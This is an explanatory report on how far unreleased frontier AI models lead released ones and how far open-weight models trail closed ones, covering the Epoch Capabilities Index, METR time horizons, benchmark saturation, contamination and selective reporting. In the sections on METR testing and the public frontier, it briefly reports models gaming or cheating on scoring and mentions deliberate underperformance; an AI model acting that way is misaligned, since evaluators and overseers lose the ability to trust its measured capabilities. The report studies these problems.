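# Measuring the capability gap between public and private AI

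## Three gaps and the units to measure them in

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable models. The public can use a model once its developer sells access to it or publishes it. Before then, the developer can test it, use it internally, or abandon it. The capability gap between public and private AI is the difference between what released and unreleased models can do. The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date, and the public frontier consists of the most capable models that anyone can use at that date.

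Lawmakers want a figure for this gap because they have to decide when a developer's duties begin. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlines five principles for legislation. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the risk assessments he proposes would cover training and internal use as well as sale. Such a duty would mostly change when models are assessed if unreleased models are barely ahead of public ones, but if they are far ahead, it would cover models that an assessment at release would catch late or miss entirely.

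The gap matters to security officials because it affects how valuable a stolen model would be. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary favouring stronger protection, argues that a rival state hoping to reach the leading edge would have to steal an unreleased model, since a released one is already months old. Forecasters worry that a trend line through released models ends at a point that developers may have passed some time ago. Public debate has also intensified. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposed that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had it for 90 days. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited unnamed sources who call the unreleased models far more powerful than the released ones.

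### What "private" can mean

Three different comparisons go under the name of public against private, and a figure for one is a poor guide to another.

Most news coverage concerns the gap between released and unreleased models. The public can download a released model or use it through a paid service. An unreleased model has been trained, but only its developer or a few partners the developer chooses can use it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back an experimental model that was better at competition mathematics and had solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. AI Frontiers expected the wait for that model to last months.

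Another gap separates open-weight models from closed ones. Weights are the numbers in a model's network that training adjusts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. Both kinds can be publicly released, so this gap can exist without any secret model. Researchers usually state it as a lag in months. During 2025, a method called distillation tended to shorten that lag. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's skill cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes researchers who tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from leading ones. It adds that distillation can spread capabilities even from closed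 models, though it cannot directly advance the state of the art. Distillation also requires the teacher's outputs, which outsiders cannot collect from an unreleased model.

The remaining comparison sets university and government research against company research. It concerns who can build and study frontier models, not who can use them. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few universities could spend on one project. On 5 November 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most research happens inside the frontier companies, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to judge how fast it moves. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries his statement in full. McCandlish is an interested party and gave no number, so his remark supports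 the claim that this gap exists but doesn't indicate its size.

The three gaps can change independently. If a company holds back its newest model for an extra six months, the gap between released and unreleased models grows, but open-weight developers gain on the best closed model on sale because it hasn't improved. A university lab can download the open-weight models, so it gets closer to the companies' customers in the models it can use, even as it falls further behind in what it could train itself.

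### From training run to release

Bengio and colleagues divide model development into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. They then pretrain the model on that data, adjusting its weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" with broad knowledge and little polish. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Outsiders see almost nothing of a pretraining run unless the company discloses it. In November 2026, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, La Nación reported.

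Later training, called post-training, makes the base model useful. Developers train it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. One pretraining run can therefore yield a series of versions with slightly different abilities, so "the company's unreleased model" may refer to several models.

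Outsiders usually hear of these versions late. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and published the results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from those results. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022.

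A developer can use a model internally well before releasing it to customers. AI Frontiers states that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company. According to La Nación, Anthropic has begun an experimental 14-day wait between the end of a model's training and its use in research on the next model's capabilities. Outsiders depend on invitation or accident to learn about a model at this stage. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Companies sometimes publish results from unreleased models, and employees sometimes talk to reporters.

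Outsiders can learn much more about a model once it is released. The developer normally publishes a system card, which reports test results and safety findings, and anyone who pays can run their own tests. If the model is open-weight, outsiders can also examine and retrain its parameters. But they are often testing a whole product rather than a model alone. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with web access, content filters and other software. Company staff may use different software around the model, in which case comparing their results with a customer's mixes differences between models with differences in software.

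Any claim that private AI is "six months ahead" also depends on the stage from which the months are counted. Counting from the end of training, from first internal use, or from the first test result gives different figures for the same model.

### Points and months

Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They can measure the gap between two groups of models as the difference in their scores on a given date, or as a lag, which is the time between the leading group reaching a given score and the following group reaching it.

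A(t) is the leading group's best score at date t, and B(t) is the following group's. The difference in score is D = A(t) − B(t). The lag is the time L for which B(t) = A(t − L). The invented figures below show two series of models over two years on an imaginary index.

| Date | Series A (unreleased), best score | Series B (released), best score | Difference in score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | 95 | 5 points | unknown: no earlier scores for A |
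| July, year 1 | 105 | 100 | 5 points | 6 months |
| January, year 2 | 110 | 105 | 5 points | 6 months |
| July, year 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 points | 6 months |
| January, year 3 | 140 | 120 | 20 points | 6 months |

The gap here is still six months, but it has quadrupled in points because series A sped up and series B followed the same path half a year later. The gap can also shrink in months while staying the same in points. If series B had been at 135 in January of year 3, the gap would have been 5 points, as in year 1. But if series A rose steadily from July, it had passed 135 only six weeks earlier, so the gap would have been six weeks instead of six months.

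To convert a lag into a difference in score, multiply it by the leading group's average pace over that lag. In the last row, half a year at 40 points a year gives 20 points. Patel applies this to the companies when he writes that, as progress speeds up, the same calendar gap between internal and external models means a larger gap in capability.

The research group Epoch AI fits a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to each model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version, AECI, which includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models and uses a different scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reported. If the time lag between Anthropic's unreleased and released models stayed the same, that acceleration alone would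 nearly double the gap in AECI points.

Converting points to time requires assuming a pace of progress, and the result depends on that pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, read METR's chart and found two unreleased Anthropic models 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date. That gap is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year, or about six weeks at half that pace. The reading is informal, and dprkay assumes that each pair is two versions of one pretrained model. If so, the three weeks measure only what later training added.

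Each unit has limitations. Measuring a lag requires a history of the leading group's scores, which outsiders seldom have for unreleased models. The lag behind the newest model is also incomplete, because nobody can know how long series B will take to reach 140 until it gets there. A difference in score can shrink because the benchmark is too easy to separate the models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how models "saturate" a benchmark, scoring near the top, almost as soon as researchers introduce it. Two models that both score 98% look equal, even if they would be far apart on harder tasks.

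### One skill at a time

The August 2025 example concerned mathematics, so it does not show that OpenAI's held-back model was ahead of GPT-5 at everything. Second Thoughts notes that performance on one benchmark is weak evidence about performance on another. Bengio and colleagues call current abilities "jagged" because leading systems manage some very hard tasks but fail at easier-looking ones, such as counting the objects in a picture.

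Training choices cause part of this unevenness. Reinforcement learning works well where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code, so a company that spends heavily on it may build a large private lead in those subjects and little elsewhere. Patel points out that a model for internal AI research doesn't need to be good at slide decks or animated videos, and that developers train a model further for general use before releasing it. A released model could therefore match or even beat a more advanced internal one at office work. Safeguards widen the gap in fields such as biology and hacking, where filters may block customers from using abilities the model has.

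Even within one skill, the gap can depend on how strict the test is. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model at 50% success, the highest recorded at the time. At 80% success it was 27 minutes, about the same as older models. On these figures, a user who needs reliability would see hardly any of the large advance measured at 50% success.

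### Four questions for every indicator

No single indicator covers all of this, so the same four questions apply to each: does it cover unreleased models, who produces it, can others check it, and how quickly does it go out of date? METR's study of Anthropic is a good test case because METR had far more access than most evaluators get.

METR's estimate included unreleased models, and this changed the result. Anthropic's system card for a released model, Haiku 5.5, reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained. The shape of the curve matters more than this small difference, since 1.7 lies inside METR's confidence interval. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that the released models alone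 could be explained by a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change in pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay accepts that a jump alone does not fit, but finds that a jump plus a more moderate acceleration fits quite well.

Who produces an indicator matters because companies select what they publish. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR read both the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August 2026 and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though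 the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

The study is hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot repeat the analysis. McCandlish conceded this in the statement that ETV Bharat carried, but defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

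Even indicators that anyone can check go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used evidence from public models to warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Figures for unreleased models may be out of date within weeks. A complete survey of Anthropic's models at the end of July 2026 could have included Model 2, but by the end of October Anthropic had finished training two more.

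## Tests of released models

Outsiders can check the test scores of released models more easily than any other evidence about the frontier. The scores show how capable the best released models are, and nobody can say how far ahead an unreleased model is without knowing that level and its margin of error. Two widely quoted measures of capability are the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, which each combine many test results into one number per model.

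### One scale from many benchmarks

Researchers can compare two models directly only if both took the same benchmark, and its difficulty has to suit both models. A test that is too hard hides differences just as a saturated one does. GPT-2 was far more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the ECI. The authors work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the research. They assume that every AI model has a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then:

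score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, α is large, and scores rise from near 0% to near 100% over a small increase in capability.

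The paper uses WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, as its fixed point, setting its slope to 1 and its difficulty to 0. It estimates a capability of 1.60 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The first row below uses those values in the equation, and the second row does the same for an invented, harder benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 (C = 1.60) | GPT-5 (C = 2.65) | Difference in score |
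|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (α = 1, D = 0) | 83% | 93% | 10 points |
| Invented benchmark (α = 3, D = 2.65) | 4% | 50% | 46 points |

The two models are 1.05 units apart in both rows. Someone who saw only the WinoGrande scores might think GPT-5 a modest improvement.

The equation can also convert a score into a capability. When a benchmark is nearly saturated, a small difference in score implies a large difference in capability. If GPT-5 had scored 95.4% on WinoGrande instead of 93.4%, its capability judged by that test alone would be 3.03 instead of 2.65. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), so the increase would equal about eight months of progress. A rise from 50% to 52% would represent less than two months. A benchmark therefore stops being useful for measuring a gap before any model scores 100% on it.

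Nobody can observe C, D or α directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They then fitted the capabilities (C), difficulties (D) and slopes (α) so that predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The fit can place models that never took the same test on one scale if other models link them. For example, it can compare a 2021 model with a 2025 model if each shares some benchmarks with a 2023 model.

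The units are arbitrary. Epoch scales its public index, the ECI, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, those models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one of the paper's units equals roughly 24 ECI points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

Ho and colleagues concede that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a company's unreleased model were far ahead only in coding, its lead would look smaller on a composite index than on a coding test.

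### The public frontier since 2024

Epoch AI has published a list of the models that had the highest ECI score when they were released, using data from 1 September 2026. The table shows some of them, starting with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

| Model | Developer | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
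| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed point |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

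A straight line fitted to the 13 record-holding reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, and one fitted to ten earlier record-holders that were not reasoning models rises by 6. In a previous analysis, Epoch AI split data from December 2021 onward at April 2024 and found a rise of about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after it. The two methods give similar estimates of the recent pace but different estimates of the speed-up.

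Individual scores are less certain. Claude Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, equivalent to five and a half months of progress at 14 points a year. The model leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, or about three weeks, and their intervals overlap almost entirely.

Epoch also re-estimates old scores, because a new result for any model can shift the fit for the rest. In another edition of its table, GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 156.6, a difference of 2.7. The September data give 161.7 and 154.6, a difference of 7.1. At 14 points a year, the first difference equals a little over two months and the second about six. Comparisons between an unreleased model and the public frontier should therefore take both scores from the same edition of the same index. Anthropic's AECI scores cannot be added to Epoch's table.

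The September data are already out of date, as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two later models lead the index. Epoch's trend line, extended to late November 2026, predicts a score of 168.6 for the next record-holder, with a 90% interval of 165.0 to 174.7. If a company announced an unreleased model with a score in that range, the score would not show a break from the public trend.

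### From task length to time horizon

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than ECI points because it measures the length of tasks a model can complete, in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have doubled faster since 2024.

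METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR estimates the time for tasks where it has no reliable human result.

To test a model, METR's staff first try it on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a separate test set, for about a thousand runs in all. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

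Finally, METR fits another logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of that time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen:

chance of success = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

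METR's first time-horizon estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the model's whole curve and give a β of about 0.41, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. The predicted success rate is 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks. Such a shallow curve makes H hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in success rates moves the 50% point a long way. METR's 95% confidence interval for this model's H ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

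A model with a five-hour horizon will complete some sixteen-hour tasks and fail some short ones, so Epoch's page is loose in describing the horizon as the longest task a model can complete. The hours are the time a human needs for the task, and the AI usually takes several times less. These humans are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day, so METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as a day's work by an experienced employee.

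The two public measures largely agree. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons (R² = 0.85). Their formula for predicting horizons from scores gives o3 a horizon of 108 minutes. This agreement supports the order in which the measures rank the models, although both rely on tasks that a computer can mark and could miss the same abilities.

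### Running out of long tasks

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, and only five take a human 16 hours or more. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it passes. Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the result depends on a few runs on a few tasks. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

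METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. Counting those runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate, and there were too few long tasks to constrain it. The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress, which is longer than most claims about the size of the private lead.

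Other suites have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how long a task the model can do without writing out its reasoning, which is a different measure from METR's. Astra could do almost all the tasks in the suite, so the estimate was imprecise, at between 8 minutes and an hour.

METR released a new version of its plot on 20 November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that METR had added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Capabilities that a computer can check were still improving exponentially, but results were weaker where the work called for judgement. METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Kinniment and colleagues base the update on public models, so it covers a wider range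 of tasks but still leaves out private models.

Even below the ceiling, a model's time horizon is much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a re-analysis posted on LessWrong, varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

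An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out when METR compares two models on one suite, but it matters when a company measures its own model against different human completion times. An error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. Some errors also differ between models. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

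Equal ratios between time horizons may not represent equal gains in capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This matters less for a gap between two current frontier models, because the relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time is close to a straight line outside that flat range.

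A harder objection is that the tasks may not represent real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Hong's result supports the objection: six models, including the two that top the ECI, all fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its own employees. METR accepts part of this, having found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running automatic checks. These findings don't refute the trend on checkable tasks, but they do mean that a private model's lead on these measures, in points or months, is a poor guide to how much more useful it is.

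### How scores go wrong

Changing the harness can affect a model's score more than a year of model development does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover, and humans can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context as it works. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with those of other developers.

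If a company tested its unreleased model in the second harness and a public model in the first, it could report a 37-point gap even if the models were identical. The ECI cannot fully correct for this because many of its scores come from outside sources that tested different models with different harnesses.

Faulty tasks usually lower benchmark scores. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems. In February OpenAI had audited SWE-bench Verified, focusing on 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a perfect programmer would score roughly 84% if every faulty test rejected every correct answer. When public models score near such a limit, a better private model would show no lead, and a model that scored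 above the limit might have learned the tests rather than the skill they are meant to measure.

That last possibility is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in the training data. Truong, Wang and colleagues describe an early case in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones. OpenAI's audit also found that frontier models had seen some SWE-bench problems in training. Contamination can distort comparisons between models as well as individual scores, because a newer model has usually had more chances to see the questions. Part of its apparent lead over an older, released model may therefore come from memorization.

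Developers can also choose which results the public sees. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Picking the best of many variants inflates the score even without cheating. If all 27 were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the top score would be about two standard deviations above the average. In April 2025, the site's operators announced rule changes after it emerged that Meta's high-ranking entry was a version customised to please voters, not the one it had published. Truong and colleagues credit the site with an open ranking method but note asymmetries in data.

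METR guards against selective reporting on its own part with a rule that it publishes any estimate it can stand behind once the model is public.

### Secret questions

The obvious remedy for contamination is to hide the questions. Truong and colleagues want to keep a benchmark's content (its questions, answer keys and scoring) secret and to publish its design (what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so).

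The argument for keeping benchmark questions secret comes from economics. A benchmark's creator sets the rules first, and a developer then decides where to spend effort. A developer who knows the exact questions can work on those alone, but if the questions are hidden and keep changing, the developer does better by improving the underlying skill. The drawback is that the same model may get different scores if it is submitted twice.

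AI tests need stricter secrecy than human exams. A student remembers only a few questions afterward, but the developer of a closed model could log all of them, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the tester must send every question there. METR tests open-weight models only through services that promise to keep no data from its private tasks. An outsider with a secret test depends even more on the developer if the model is unreleased, because the developer must agree to run the questions or give the tester access.

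When test questions are secret, the public also has to trust whoever holds them. Some organisations that run private benchmarks also sell access or advice to the companies they rank, and Truong and colleagues worry that these organisations might shape a test to suit paying clients. They contrast Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards, where a company keeps the data and much of the design private, with Stanford's HELM, which publishes everything and is therefore open to contamination. A face-recognition test run by NIST, the US standards institute, comes closer to what they want. NIST is a neutral government body that holds the images, often keeps them secret even after the test, and publishes detailed reports.

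Publishing the design would address much of the distrust, but only the owner can check hidden questions for mistakes, so users would still have to trust the owner about how many remain. OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench and find its faults because the tasks were public.

### The public frontier as a floor

The best model in existence is at least as capable as the best released one, so public scores give a lower bound on the state of the art. A weak harness or a broken task makes this bound too low, as would a model that deliberately underperformed, but the bound still holds. Contamination, uncounted cheating and hand-picked variants are more serious because they can raise scores above what any model can really do. The bound is therefore most reliable for tests with fresh or secret questions and a stated rule on cheating.

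The floor also rises late. METR says that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. In early September 2026, its page still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which was released in April. Epoch's index covers more models and can also be used to measure the lag between open-weight and closed models, since the public can use both. It has no series of scores for unreleased models, so it can't be used to measure the gap between them and released ones.

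Claude Fable 5 set the record on 9 June 2026, and no model in Epoch's table had beaten it by 13 August. By then the trend line was 2 points above the record, or about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate, but that gap is within the error of Fable 5's score. Either slower progress or companies holding back finished models would produce such a flat stretch. METR's later study showed that Anthropic finished training at least one unreleased model that July. The public scores for those months would be the same whether that model was slightly better than Fable 5 or far ahead of it.

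## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anyone can test released models, whether open-weight or closed, and researchers have repeatedly measured the lag between the two since 2025. Their estimates range from about three to ten months.

### Timing the delay at each score

The threshold method is the simplest way to measure the lag. A researcher sets thresholds at regular intervals on a benchmark, such as every five percentage points, and finds the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each one. The lag is the average number of months between the two models' releases.

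OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first closed model to pass several benchmark thresholds. R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, passed several of the same thresholds. R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview, so the delay for each of those shared thresholds, measured by release date, is about 4.3 months.

The method works only if the benchmark's operators have tested every important model. If they skipped the open model that would have crossed a threshold first, the delay looks too long, and if they skipped the closed one, it looks too short. Researchers therefore have to judge which thresholds to discard. Luck also affects the measured delay, because the first model to cross a threshold has often scored a little above its true level. Operators usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed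 models more chances of a lucky early crossing.

Researchers can't measure the delay between closed and open models passing a capability threshold until an open model passes it, so they can date each delay to the open model's release. The result then shows how far back the closed models that today's best open model can match were released. It doesn't show how long open developers will need to match today's best closed model.

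The measured delay can double depending on what counts as catching up. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) also measured from the release of o1-preview but found a delay of 8.5 months. They combined several reasoning benchmarks into one score and counted the delay as over only when an open model had closed the whole gap. R1 was initially 12.1 points behind, and an updated version closed the gap in May 2025.

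### Estimates from three to ten months

In October 2025 Epoch AI compared open and closed models released since January 2023 on the ECI. Open models trailed by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch reported as "3 months". They scored an average of 7 points lower (interval 0 to 14). DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, but Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

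Epoch AI repeated the estimate for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found an average lag of four months and an average difference of 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. The two lags are not enough to show that the gap widened, because four months is well within the earlier interval. Epoch also changed its method, averaging the delay across index scores in the first estimate and across days in the second.

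The measured lag is much longer on benchmarks that keep their test questions secret. In spring 2026, the threshold method applied to 17 benchmarks gave a lag of 4 to 6 months on the nine public ones and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones. The calculation used about 110 separate delays. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) released in June. On 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. On one that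 involves 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

AISI regards the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. Its headline lag of 4 to 7 months is also too short for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model it tested. On that 32-step range, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it came out. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models by more than seven months on this range.

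Later estimates are near the top of AISI's range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch, used a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. It found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a very different skill, reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

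| Estimate | Models or period | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months |
| Threshold method, 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Nine public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Threshold method, 17 benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Eight private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
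| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

### Eight points or four months

Epoch's two figures for the gap in early 2026, 8 ECI points and four months, appear to contradict each other. The closed frontier has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes 6.4 to 6.9 months.

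The lag in months can be shorter than the gap in points suggests, partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 until a new release raises the record to 158, and four months later the best open model reaches 150, leaving a gap of 8 points. For each day, Epoch finds the last date on which the closed record was no higher than the best open model's score, and counts the days since. Here that date is the day before the new closed release, so the lag is four months. On the trend line, an 8-point gain takes more than six months, but in this example it came from a single release.

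Real jumps are smaller. The 13 reasoning models that held the ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026 arrived about seven and a half weeks apart. On average, Epoch starts counting the lag half an interval later than a smooth trend would imply. This shortens the expected lag by almost a month, to between 5.5 and 6 months.

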